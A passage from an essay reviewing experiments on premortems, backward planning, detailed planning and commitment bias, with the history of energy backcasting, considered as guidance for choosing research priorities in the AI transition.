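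Confidence fell more after the premortem than in either of the other groups. Imagining success made no detectable difference compared with the unrelated task. This is mildly reassuring for backcasting, since one might expect people who have just explained a success to think it more likely. But each group had only about 18 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase, and people are unlikely to become overly enthusiastic about a plan to change a password. In a second experiment with 43 students, the researchers found no difference in confidence between those who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group.

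Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) worked on a much larger scale in *Problems with Premortems*, recruiting 2,345 participants online. They ran a pilot and three preregistered studies, recording the plan for each of the three beforehand.

| Task | Participants | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Fantasy football predictions | 708 | Yes |
| Achieving a health goal | 615 | No |
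| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

Participants first made a prediction or set themselves a goal. Those doing a premortem then imagined that the outcome had been bad, and those doing a preparade imagined that it had been good. Those doing a "preflection" imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. A control group skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions, apparently always the premortem and the preparade, plus either the preflection or the control group.

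People in the exercises listed at least two reasons for the outcome they had imagined. Everyone then had a chance to improve their result, for instance by doing some research or changing a prediction. Finally, they reported how well they expected to do, except in the anagram pilot, where they reported this before they had a chance to improve their result.

The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. Part of that gap could come from the preparade raising confidence, although Keysor and colleagues found no sign that imagining success did so. The premortem also changed what people blamed, and they were more likely to cite causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias and warn that reducing one bias can make another worse.

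Some of that blame may be fair. A fan who has studied the teams carefully and still gets the playoffs wrong may well have been unlucky, because one injury can ruin a good prediction. Someone who intends to try hard should also expect that if they fail, the cause will be something other than laziness. This defence is weaker for a health goal, because effort presumably matters much more there and people often fail to act on good intentions.

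When someone is choosing what to work on, the useful reasons for success or failure are the ones they can control. A safety researcher doing a premortem on the AI transition could list reckless companies and rival governments and still not know what to work on. A preparade seems more likely to produce a list of actions people took. It has the opposite risk, because people who attribute an imagined success to their own skill may be overestimating their own role. A company, for example, could easily give its own safety team most of the credit.

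The groups did not differ in what they did to improve their results, whatever advantage the preparade had in its list of reasons. A better list of reasons therefore doesn't automatically lead to better use of time. This counts against the advocates' prediction that people who write out a path will change their work, but I don't think it counts very heavily. These were online participants with one brief opportunity to act, and many may have wanted to finish and be paid whichever exercise they had done.

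The website Farnam Street recommends using both assumptions. One group imagines that the plan was a disaster, and another imagines that it was a great success. Everyone works alone on a list or, preferably, a story, and the team uses both sets of reasons to improve the plan. This seems sensible if people come up with different causes in the two exercises. But Gandhi and colleagues assigned each person to only one exercise, so their results can't show whether doing both would lead to more action than doing just one.

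### When professional planners explain a success

An older experiment comes closer to backcasting than any of these. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, recruited 64 people with an average of 20 years of business experience. About two thirds worked for a large information-processing company, and the rest were business school faculty who advised it. Each participant played the head of strategic planning at a small company, once looking forward and once looking back. Each time, they had about an hour to read a description of the company and three scenarios for its industry and write a plan.

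In the forward session, participants wrote down the strategies they would adopt. In the backward session, they imagined that six years had passed and the company had done well, and they reconstructed the strategies that had led to its success. Half of the participants did the backward session first, and the experimenters also varied which company was paired with each session.

Looking back produced an average of 15.0 planning statements, compared with 13.5 for looking forward. The 11 percent increase is much smaller than the well-known figure of 30 percent. Two retired corporate planners then rated every plan on 18 questions about how comprehensive, credible and consistent it was. They found no significant difference on any question or on the total.

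Rollier and Turner write in their summary that the backward plans received higher ratings overall, but those ratings come from a separate exercise in which the judges gave points to each statement and added them up, so longer plans tended to score higher. The average points per statement did not differ, and neither did the number of statements specific enough to implement, a count that excluded statements like "increase market share". The extra statements may therefore have been mostly vague. However, the two judges' scores agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35, so a real improvement in quality could have gone unnoticed.

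The method may suit some people better than others. When Rollier and Turner asked participants to look back, 20 of the 64 wrote nothing in the past tense, which suggests they never really adopted the imagined viewpoint. The half who used the past tense most got somewhat higher ratings for their backward plans than for their forward ones, while the other half got slightly lower ratings for their backward plans. But the experimenters divided the participants after seeing the plans, and the people who used the past tense also tended to write better forward plans. They may have been better planners, or more willing to do what the experimenters asked.

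The experiment also offers a little evidence about anchoring. After each session, participants rated the backward scenarios as neither more realistic nor more likely than the forward ones. They also listed about the same number of conditions to monitor that might be reasons to change strategy, with an average of 2.5 looking back and 2.6 looking forward. If an hour of explaining a success had made people cling to it, they might have listed fewer of these conditions when looking back. However, the experimenters had written the scenarios, and people may be much more attached to a future they have spent months inventing themselves.

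Rollier and Turner also describe a 1984 field study by Boland, who gave managers at a film lending library invented accounts for several future years. He asked them to treat the accounts as real and explain how the library had arrived there. One manager turned against an activity he had previously wanted to fund. "I would have been for it looking forward," he said, but looking back he didn't like what had happened. Advocates of success stories report this kind of change in priorities, and here it happened to someone with a real budget. But the study had no comparison group, and nobody could tell whether the activity would have been a mistake.

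A newer trial tested how a success-oriented exercise affected actual performance. In *Tackling upcoming projects* (2023), Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues asked 119 teams of three to solve a fictional murder by working through 20 puzzles. About half the teams first held an "event preview", a five-to-seven-minute discussion in which they described what they expected and what result they wanted, considered what could help or hinder them, and agreed on a plan of action. These teams solved an average of 9.2 puzzles, compared with 8.0 for the others.

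That is a worthwhile gain from a few minutes of talking, but talking of any kind may have helped. The other teams didn't have a different discussion for comparison, so five minutes on how to divide up the puzzles might have worked equally well. In the preview, teams discuss obstacles as well as success, and nobody has to pretend that the event is over. Schollaert and colleagues say they don't know how far people can simulate extremely uncertain situations, and the AI transition is surely one of those.

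### Longer projects

In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, on a year-long project. Each team did a premortem early on and then revised its plan. Teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. The reasons mainly concerned carrying out the design, communication within the team and the complexity of the game, such as having too many levels. These are largely within a team's control, unlike the luck and weather that Gandhi and colleagues' participants blamed. Perhaps people see their own weaknesses more easily when they will spend a year on a project and already know their colleagues.

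Even so, few of the teams simplified their games, though they had identified excessive complexity as a likely cause of failure and written down a remedy. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such exercises to set priorities, because ranking research means giving some of it up. A research group could likewise add precautions to its plans without dropping any projects.

Dickinson describes a more encouraging study by Luth and colleagues, with 187 undergraduates in six classes. Students who did a premortem became better at taking their teammates' perspectives, and the improvement lasted through the semester. Teams also took steps to improve their results. Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, because a field study of eight task forces found that teams were most open to changing how they worked around the midpoint. The game developers did their premortem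 near the start, when they may still have been too fond of their designs to cut anything. Dickinson tried the idea out and got feedback from 14 business students, which is enough to show that people find it practical but not that it works.

Organisations have used premortems for longer than any experiment has lasted. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It reports that the technique greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But EFCOG had already chosen premortems as a good practice before writing the review, and a premortem's list of risks doesn't show what the same team would have found by other means.

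A proper test on research priorities would need roughly 100 research teams in each condition, and their results would take years. That many teams would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one from the event preview, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test would also need a measure equivalent to the number of puzzles solved, and the outcome of the AI transition comes too late to serve as one. Experts could rate the teams' choices instead, as they did for the torpedo plan, but there they could check against the history of the real project. Here they would have to judge the research by the same sort of argument about the future that the exercise was supposed to improve.

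## Experiments on planning backward and on the effects of detail

Unlike a preparade, a complete success story puts its steps in order and gives many of them a date and an actor. Psychologists have mostly tested order and detail in separate experiments, on tasks that take from an afternoon to a few months.

### Planning from the last step to the first

In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) ran what they call the first empirical tests of the method. In each of four experiments, they told some people to plan a task from the last step to the first, others from the first step to the last, and a third group simply to plan. Everyone then predicted when they would finish.

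In the first experiment, students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and all they had to do before an 8 p.m. dinner date was get ready for it. In the second, they imagined a 12-page paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for each day they handed it in early. In the last two, people planned real projects of their own, such as an essay, a wedding slideshow or a bathroom renovation. The table shows how long before the deadline participants expected to finish.

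| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Long paper (imagined) | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online participants' own projects | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline every time, although they didn't expect the work itself to take more hours. Wiese and colleagues infer that the backward planners allowed more time for things outside the task, such as interruptions and procrastination. If our family planned its packing this way, it might still allow 20 hours for the boxes but remember that the grandparents are visiting on the second weekend in June.

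Only the last experiment compared predictions with results. Two weeks later, 125 of the 187 participants reported that they had finished their projects. These are their averages, in days before the deadline:

| Planning order | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward (44 people) | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward (43 people) | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| No set order (38 people) | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

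The backward planners' average prediction was almost exactly right. Wiese and colleagues say this is because backward planning made people predict later finishes without affecting when they actually finished. This explains the difference from forward planners reasonably well, but it works less well for the people who had no set order, whose predictions were only 0.18 days more optimistic than the backward planners' but who finished 0.85 days later. The differences in finishing times were not statistically significant and may be due to chance, but if so, some of the improvement in accuracy may be too. The averages also leave out everyone who hadn't finished, and those people probably made some of the worst predictions.

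Another possible explanation is anchoring in its original sense, where people who start planning at the deadline stay too close to that date. In earlier work by Buehler and Griffin with Johanna Peetz, people predicted earlier finishes when they began from today's date and adjusted than when they began from the deadline. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains the whole effect, because their backward planners also reported more insights and obstacles. To the extent that it does, planning backward helps only because people usually predict finishing too early and somebody else has set the deadline. Someone who writes a success story ending in 2045 has chosen the date, and it could pull every earlier estimate in the story towards it.

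Whether backward planning reveals missing steps matters more for research priorities. Participants rated how much the exercise had helped them clarify steps, think of new ones and foresee problems. For the imagined date, backward planners rated it 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 in the other two groups. Their ratings were also higher for the imagined paper and for the online participants' projects, but not for the students' own projects. Backward planners expected more obstacles in the two imagined tasks, but not in the two experiments with real tasks.

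The plans changed less than these ratings suggest. Backward planners listed significantly more steps only for the date, averaging 12.9 compared with about 11.6 for everyone else. Rollier and Turner's experiment found the same 11 percent increase. Wiese and colleagues also report a gain in steps when they pool all four experiments, but the effect sizes they list for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first and don't match the fourth's results, so the separate experiments are a safer guide. They suggest that backward planning often makes people feel they have discovered something, but much less often leads them to list more steps.

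### More cautious about time, more hopeful about success

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) studied motivation in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*. They ran five studies with about 300 university students in total, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. Iasevoli (2018) describes two of them in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school arranged 15 activities to prepare for an imagined interview at their dream company. In both, the students who worked backward said they would put in more effort.

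Participants in these two studies received all 15 activities in advance, so the studies could not test whether planning backward helps people notice missing activities. But planning backward also increased motivation when students had to think of the activities themselves. Backward planners had higher expectations of success and felt less time pressure when goals were complex, but planning order made little difference when goals were simple.

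Some evidence suggests that the extra motivation was useful. In one study, two groups of students made plans for a final exam, and one group planned backward. The groups had hoped for similar grades, but the backward planners scored higher.

So the method seems to make people expect to finish later and also feel more confident of succeeding. The two effects are compatible. Our family might move its estimate for the last box from 24 June to 28 June, giving up spare days it was never going to have, and still become more confident of being out of the flat on the 30th because it has seen how everything fits.

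The explanations are harder to reconcile. Wiese and colleagues think that planning backward brings obstacles to mind because it interrupts the smooth story of success people usually tell themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, a planner who starts from the goal assumes that the effort succeeded, while one who starts from the present has to think about what might go wrong. If the second explanation is correct, backcasting could make people overlook the obstacles it is supposed to reveal. Wiese and colleagues also found no consistent effect on time pressure in the experiments where they measured it, so the relief from time pressure that Park and colleagues observed may depend on the task.

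Two master's theses suggest the motivational benefit is fragile. Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, asked undergraduates to describe an ideal future self and then plan a path to it, which is much closer to backcasting than revising for an exam is. Across three studies, she found some evidence that backward planning increased motivation for short-term visions, but none for long-term ones. Backward planning also did not make the imagined future feel closer. Boulton calls the findings relatively inconsistent and advises companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

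Ünlü (2024), in *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, asked 104 people to put 19 activities in order for a company event that was either one month or six months away. Planning backward had no effect on motivation, and people rated it harder than planning forward (4.8 versus 3.4 out of 7). With one month to go, backward planners were significantly less confident of success than forward planners. With six months to go, they were slightly more confident, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ünlü writes in the abstract that backward planning raises expectations of success, but the comparisons in the thesis don't show this.

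Neither thesis is strong enough to overturn the published studies. But the AI transition is more like Boulton's long-term visions than like an exam next month. An exam also has a syllabus, so a more motivated student will probably study roughly the right things, whereas a researcher motivated by a success story could spend the extra effort on the wrong project.

### Detailed plans and late finishes

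The criticism that stories cause anchoring is mainly about their detail. When people use "anchoring" for stories rather than numbers, the word covers three harms: believing the story too strongly, searching too narrowly for alternatives, and being reluctant to abandon the story when the evidence changes. These can occur separately. The family might not be overconfident, giving its purchase only an even chance of going through, but still never look at another house.

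The best-known evidence on excessive belief concerns the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. People made these predictions by imagining how the work would go, and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them before. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

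Planning in more detail can make people more optimistic about when they will finish a task without making them finish sooner. In *Planning, personality, and prediction* (Buehler and Griffin, 2003), some participants planned when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping, while others just said when they expected to finish. The detailed planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others about four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before.

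*The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports a study of 151 participants in which people in a planning frame of mind predicted earlier completion times for personal goals than people who were still weighing whether to pursue a goal. This also supports the idea that thinking about how to do something makes it seem quicker, though it isn't a direct replication of the shopping study.

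Breaking a task into parts sometimes has the opposite effect and makes predictions less optimistic. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found this in 2004 when they had people list a task's components, but other researchers who tried similar methods did not. Wiese and colleagues note that the technique seems to work less well when the task has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. In their own research, participants who planned forward wrote out their steps, and their predictions were still almost two days too optimistic.

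These results may mean that detail helps when it adds work the planner had forgotten, and harms when it only makes the remembered work easier to picture. "Pack the loft" is useful if the family had forgotten the loft. "On Saturday morning we'll pack the kitchen, with the radio on" adds no work to the estimate but makes the kitchen sound almost finished. A success story will contain both kinds of detail, and its writer may enjoy writing both equally.

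An obvious remedy is to imagine things going badly. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tested this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000) with students who had an assignment due within three weeks. In the first experiment, the students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of completing it. They said when they would finish if events followed that account, and then when they expected to finish.

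The worst-case writers described an average of almost six problems, and their accounts ended 0.7 days after the deadline. The realistic accounts were much closer to best cases than to worst cases, with an average of only half a problem each. But the worst-case writers still expected to finish 1.4 days before the deadline, compared with 1.5 days for the best-case writers and 1.1 days for the realistic writers, and the differences between the groups were not significant. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline, and a fifth missed it, although none had expected to.

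This result suggests that adding a disaster story may not correct a success story. The students could describe disasters but found them implausible and ignored them. Newby-Clark and colleagues got similar results when students also wrote an optimistic account. In their final experiment, however, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's completion time.

It therefore seems sensible to ask someone who did not write the story to estimate its dates. This has better support than asking the writer to be more pessimistic. Basing predictions on similar past projects also works well for ordinary tasks, and eliminated the bias in one of the 1994 experiments. This method won't do much for the AI transition as a whole, but it can help with parts of it. A writer whose story has countries signing a verification agreement within a year can look up how long arms control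 agreements have taken.

### Why details make a story convincing

Believing a story's schedule is only part of the problem, since the writer may also come to think that the events in it are more likely to happen at all. Every detail should have the opposite effect. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that either happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their demonstrations, in 1982, some professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and*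 the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its event was a special case of the first. The invasion gave a reason for relations to break down, which made the breakdown easier to imagine.

Psychologists have argued about how much of this effect comes from the wording. People make fewer errors in some versions of the problem, especially when they count cases instead of judging a single probability. But the basic effect has appeared many times. Success stories have the form that tends to produce it, because their details mostly explain how one event leads to the next.

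Suppose a story contains 20 independent details, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, but a reader who finds every sentence convincing could easily put it near 95 percent. The story may still be useful for planning. If the plan depends on only five of the details, the chance that those five are right is about 77 percent, and the plan may work even if the other 15 are wrong.

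Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Carroll found the same kind of effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or bad season.

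Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that explaining or imagining a possibility generally makes people more confident in it. He argues that to do the task, people have to assume temporarily that the possibility is true, which leads them to interpret the evidence in ways that fit it. Afterwards, they have trouble returning to their earlier view. This is a concern for backcasting, which works by assuming success.

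Neither Keysor and colleagues nor Rollier and Turner detected this increase in belief, but other studies have established it well enough that someone who has just spent months working on a success story should expect it to affect them somewhat.

Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a fictitious disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who imagined concrete symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about those symptoms. When the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. A researcher who struggles to write a success story for AI might therefore become too pessimistic, even though the story is hard to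 write partly because it requires inventing institutions that don't exist yet.

### Remedies for believing the story

Edward Hirt and Keith Markman tested a remedy in *Multiple Explanation* (1995). Some participants explained why one outcome might occur and then explained a different one, which reduced their bias towards the first. The alternative didn't have to be the opposite of the first outcome, because explaining any plausible alternative seemed to make people consider further possibilities on their own. Implausible alternatives reduced the bias much less, which fits what happened to the students who wrote worst-case accounts of their assignments.

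Someone who has written a success story in which governments agree to slow down might benefit from also explaining how things could go well without an agreement. This is easier to take seriously than a catastrophe in which every safeguard fails on the same day. The AI Futures Project similarly advises writing many scenarios, but adding more scenarios doesn't always help. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. People seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten alternatives as a sign that there weren't many. Two or three well-chosen alternatives may do more good than ten, although this experiment was about hindsight, not forecasts.

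In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes another problem, which he found when he asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. Considering the scenarios in detail made so many outcomes seem more likely that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. The exercise did not make the experts more accurate. Those who were normally the better forecasters, because they drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, were more affected than those who saw everything through one big idea. The better forecasters were apparently also better at finding reasons to take each scenario seriously.

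Tetlock's result is compatible with Hirt and Markman's. Explaining a second outcome can make an expert less attached to the first, while giving detailed attention to six outcomes can lead an expert to overrate all six. A simple precaution is to check that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. If the family puts a 60 percent chance on the purchase closing on time, 40 percent on it closing late and 30 percent on it collapsing, the total is 130 percent, and the family must lower at least one of its estimates.

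The effect of considering alternative scenarios may also depend on who writes them. Newby-Clark and colleagues observe that in earlier studies, people usually became less confident in their forecasts after writing their own alternative scenarios, but more confident after reading ones that researchers had supplied. Studies have found an improvement, a decline and no change in accuracy. So a researcher who has written one account of the future can't assume that reading five published ones will correct the effect of writing it.

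### Searching too narrowly

A planner can have sensible beliefs about how likely a story is and still fail to notice options outside it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from engineering. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave design students problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a flawed example design, and they repeated its features, including the flaws, much more often than the others did.

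The coffee cup is the most striking case because the instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces. The example had both, and students who saw it were more likely to include them in their own designs. These students produced about as many designs as the others, so they couldn't have told from the number that they had searched less widely. A team that writes a success story and then produces 20 research proposals could have the same problem if all 20 assume, for example, that one careful company leads the field.

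Later studies also found design fixation in people who weren't designers (Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg, *Following the Wrong Footsteps*, 2005) and in engineering academics (Julie Linsey and colleagues, 2010). The academics mostly did not realise how much the example had influenced them. But fixation varies between groups. In 1996, Terry Purcell and John Gero reported more of it among mechanical engineers than among industrial designers, whose training may emphasise producing varied ideas more.

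Chrysikou and Weisberg also found that people copied the example much less when they were told what was wrong with it and instructed to avoid those flaws. This remedy requires someone to already know the flaws, as the experimenters did. A critic could mark the weak steps in an AI success story before giving it to colleagues for new ideas, but only the steps the critic had noticed. Linsey and colleagues had some success giving people analogies and other ways to describe the problem, which doesn't require knowing the flaws in advance.

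In design experiments, people copy someone else's example. Julia Bayuk, Chris Janiszewski and Robyn LeBoeuf studied people's own plans in *Letting Good Opportunities Pass Us By* (2010), and found that making a concrete plan for a goal could leave people less ready to take an opportunity that served the goal but wasn't in the plan. For example, the family has planned to hire a van for 30 June, so they might pay little attention when a neighbour mentions that her brother has an empty lorry that day. E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister reported a similar drawback of specific plans in *Committed but Closed-Minded* (2012).

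In Bayuk and colleagues' experiments, the planners who missed opportunities were those in a concrete frame of mind, who concentrated on how to carry out each step. Those in a more abstract frame of mind, who thought about why they wanted the goal, were more open to opportunities. This suggests that anyone using a success story could take the simple precaution of writing down what each step is for. Someone who plans to book a van, for example, can see other options more easily if the plan also states the purpose, which is to get the furniture to the new house by the evening. Similarly, a plan to sign a treaty by 2031 leaves more options open if it says that the aim is to make sure neither country can secretly race ahead.

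The participants in these experiments were not choosing research projects, and a plan is supposed to narrow people's attention to some extent. A family moving house has to ignore some opportunities to finish packing. Narrowed attention does more harm when new opportunities are likely to be better than the ones the planner started with, and this is more likely over ten years of rapid change in AI than over a three-month house move.

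### Reluctance to abandon the plan

The third worry is that people will stay with a story after the evidence has turned against it. None of the experiments on backward planning followed people for long enough to find out. Rollier and Turner's planners could still list reasons to change strategy after looking back on a success, but this was easy to do because they had made the plan only an hour earlier, for a fictional company.

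Experiments on investment provide better evidence. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to divide research and development money between two parts of a company. Some had chosen which part to fund in an earlier round, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. When the chosen part then did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about 13 million of the next 20 million dollars, while those who had inherited the decision gave it about 9 million.

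Staw's students made a choice but did not write a story, so the experiment can't show whether months of writing would strengthen the effect. It suggests that responsibility matters, and someone who publishes a success story under their own name has taken responsibility for it. So someone else should perhaps review the evidence, as with the dates.

Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways to reduce this kind of commitment in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). One was to have people set minimum results in advance, below which they would reconsider. Another was to tell people others would judge them on how well they made the decision instead of how it turned out. Both reduced the money people put into a failing choice.

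Setting minimum results is the easier of the two to apply to a success story. If a story depends on two countries being able to verify an agreement by 2030, its writers could decide now what must be working by the end of 2028 for them to keep funding that route. They should write this down before they spend two years telling people about the route. Similarly, the family could agree in April to start looking for somewhere to rent if the purchase has no confirmed completion date by 1 June.

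## The record of backcasting in energy, sustainability and AI policy

Energy planners began writing backcasts in the 1970s, and some of these are now old enough to compare with what happened. The experiments on planning lasted a year at most, so the older backcasts are better evidence of whether people keep using a success story after the workshop ends and what they do when events depart from it.

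### From energy paths to a method

In the early 1970s, most energy forecasters projected that the recent rapid growth in consumption would continue, and they recommended large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet the demand. In 1976 the American physicist Amory Lovins objected in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?" He described a "soft path" on which the United States used energy much more efficiently and moved to renewable sources over about 50 years, and he worked out what would have to change along the way.

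As a prediction, the soft path was close on total energy use but far off on renewables. Lovins projected that the country would use about 95 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. It used about 99, and conventional forecasts had been far higher. But he also projected that small-scale renewable technologies would supply about a third of that energy, and in 2000 all renewables supplied about 6 percent. His defenders can fairly reply that he was describing an option, which nobody took. But that also means the outcome is weak evidence of whether the backcast was any good.

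The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He turned Lovins's approach into a sequence of six steps, which he developed further in 1990:

1. Determine the objectives.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, which are outside conditions that the plan takes as given.
5. Build and analyse the scenario.
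6. Analyse its impacts on society, the economy and the environment.

If the scenario is physically inconsistent or has unacceptable effects, the planners revise it and try again. Most of this is ordinary analysis. Quist (2007) compared several versions of the method in a doctoral thesis, *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, and judged the backward reasoning itself to be the least developed part.

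In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) applied a closely related procedure to the Danish region of Zealand, with the goal of running it entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. The region used 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that demand would reach 187 by 2050 if nobody intervened. The renewable resources they could measure came to 129 petajoules, too little to meet that demand, but efficiency measures could bring it down to 75.

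Simple subtraction shows that the plan depends on cutting energy demand by at least 58 of a possible 112 petajoules. If the region achieves less than about half of the potential savings, the plan fails even if it exploits every renewable source on the list. The region would actually need to save more than this, because some energy is lost in conversion. The arithmetic can't show whether anyone will make the savings. The region has no significant authority over energy planning, so towns, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan.

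Robinson used backcasts to compare how feasible different energy futures were and what each would mean for society, politics and the environment, and he emphasised that they weren't blueprints. A forecaster in 1976 could have said, correctly, that a low-energy society was unlikely, but its likelihood depended partly on decisions that governments had not yet made. A government making those decisions needs to know what is possible.

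The founders of backcasting therefore give little support to the gate. They compared several futures, in about as much detail as an energy budget needs, to inform a choice that was still open.

In "Essence of Backcasting" (1996), the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote that the method suits complex, persistent problems that call for major change. Current trends are part of these problems, and markets don't deal with them satisfactorily because some of the costs fall on outsiders. There must also be enough time to develop radical alternatives. The AI transition seems to meet every condition except perhaps the last. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, whereas Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a transition only a few years away. A planner with so little time has to rely mostly on existing institutions and techniques, but backcasting is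 supposed to be good for imagining radically different ones.

### Three Dutch projects, years later

A Dutch government programme that ran from 1993 to 2001 turned backcasting into a group activity. Companies, researchers, officials and public interest groups worked together to write visions of life several decades ahead and plan the first steps towards them. A later European project on sustainable households used a similar approach.

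Quist returned to three of these projects five to ten years after they ended. He interviewed participants and used documents to trace which later activities had grown out of each project. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt published the work in a journal article, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (2011).

| Project | Visions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Novel protein foods | One, with substitutes replacing much of the meat people eat | A research programme and new products |
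| Shared rural land | One, with farming, nature, recreation and water supply on the same land | New regional plans and changes at a province, a water board and a water company |
| Household nutrition | Three | Very little |

The protein project was the most specific. According to Quist's lecture slides, it aimed to replace 40 percent of meat by 2040 and involved 30 researchers and nine institutes. The dairy company Campina later brought a meat substitute to market, but the agriculture ministry ended its support, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. Quist concludes that even in the two successful cases, the activity was still confined to niches.

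Six of Quist's propositions about what makes a project last distinguished the two successes from the failure. Both successful projects concentrated on a single vision that gave people a clear idea of where to go and what to do. Each had two "vision champions", people who kept promoting the idea. Senior people in the participating organisations protected the work, participants contributed money or substantial staff time, and groups of them came to share a view of the problem. The household project had none of these advantages, though its participants had the most influence over the content of the visions.

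But all six explanations rest on the same comparison of two successful projects with one failure, so any trait that the successes shared and the household project lacked would have passed the test. Both successes also came from the government programme, whereas the household project came from the European one, whose organisers had left implementation out of their method because they thought it too difficult. That omission may explain why little followed. Quist had worked on both the protein and the household projects, so he was partly evaluating his own work, although he did report that one of them had led almost nowhere.

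None of the three projects had a comparison group. Dutch companies might have developed meat substitutes anyway, since the market for vegetarian food was growing and foreign food companies outside the project were also investing in substitutes.

Even if a single vision produces more activity, planners shouldn't necessarily write only one. Quist measured how much people did afterwards and how far that activity spread, so a network that kept following a mistaken vision for ten years would score very well. This measure is nearly useless for distinguishing a vision that exposed real gaps from one that anchored people, because both would lead to years of work toward the vision.

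Two details suggest a compromise. The rural land project began with four visions and concentrated on one, while separate groups took up the other three. In both successful projects, groups kept the core of the vision for years but adapted the rest to their own circumstances. For example, people still believed that good meat substitutes mattered, but changed their minds about which products to make. Similarly, an AI planner might expect the need to verify agreements to outlast any particular device for verifying them.

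### A roadmap that planners revised in public

In May 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published *Net Zero by 2050*, probably the most influential backcast ever written. The agency started from a world energy system with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. It then used models to work out what had to happen in each sector and when, and set more than 400 milestones.

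The result included something close to a ranked research list. Technologies already on the market could deliver most of the emission cuts needed by 2030, but almost half of the cuts in 2050 would have to come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. The agency said the biggest opportunities were advanced batteries, machines that make hydrogen from water, and equipment that captures carbon dioxide from the air. It also calculated that governments needed to spend about $90 billion on demonstration projects before 2030, but they had budgeted roughly $25 billion.

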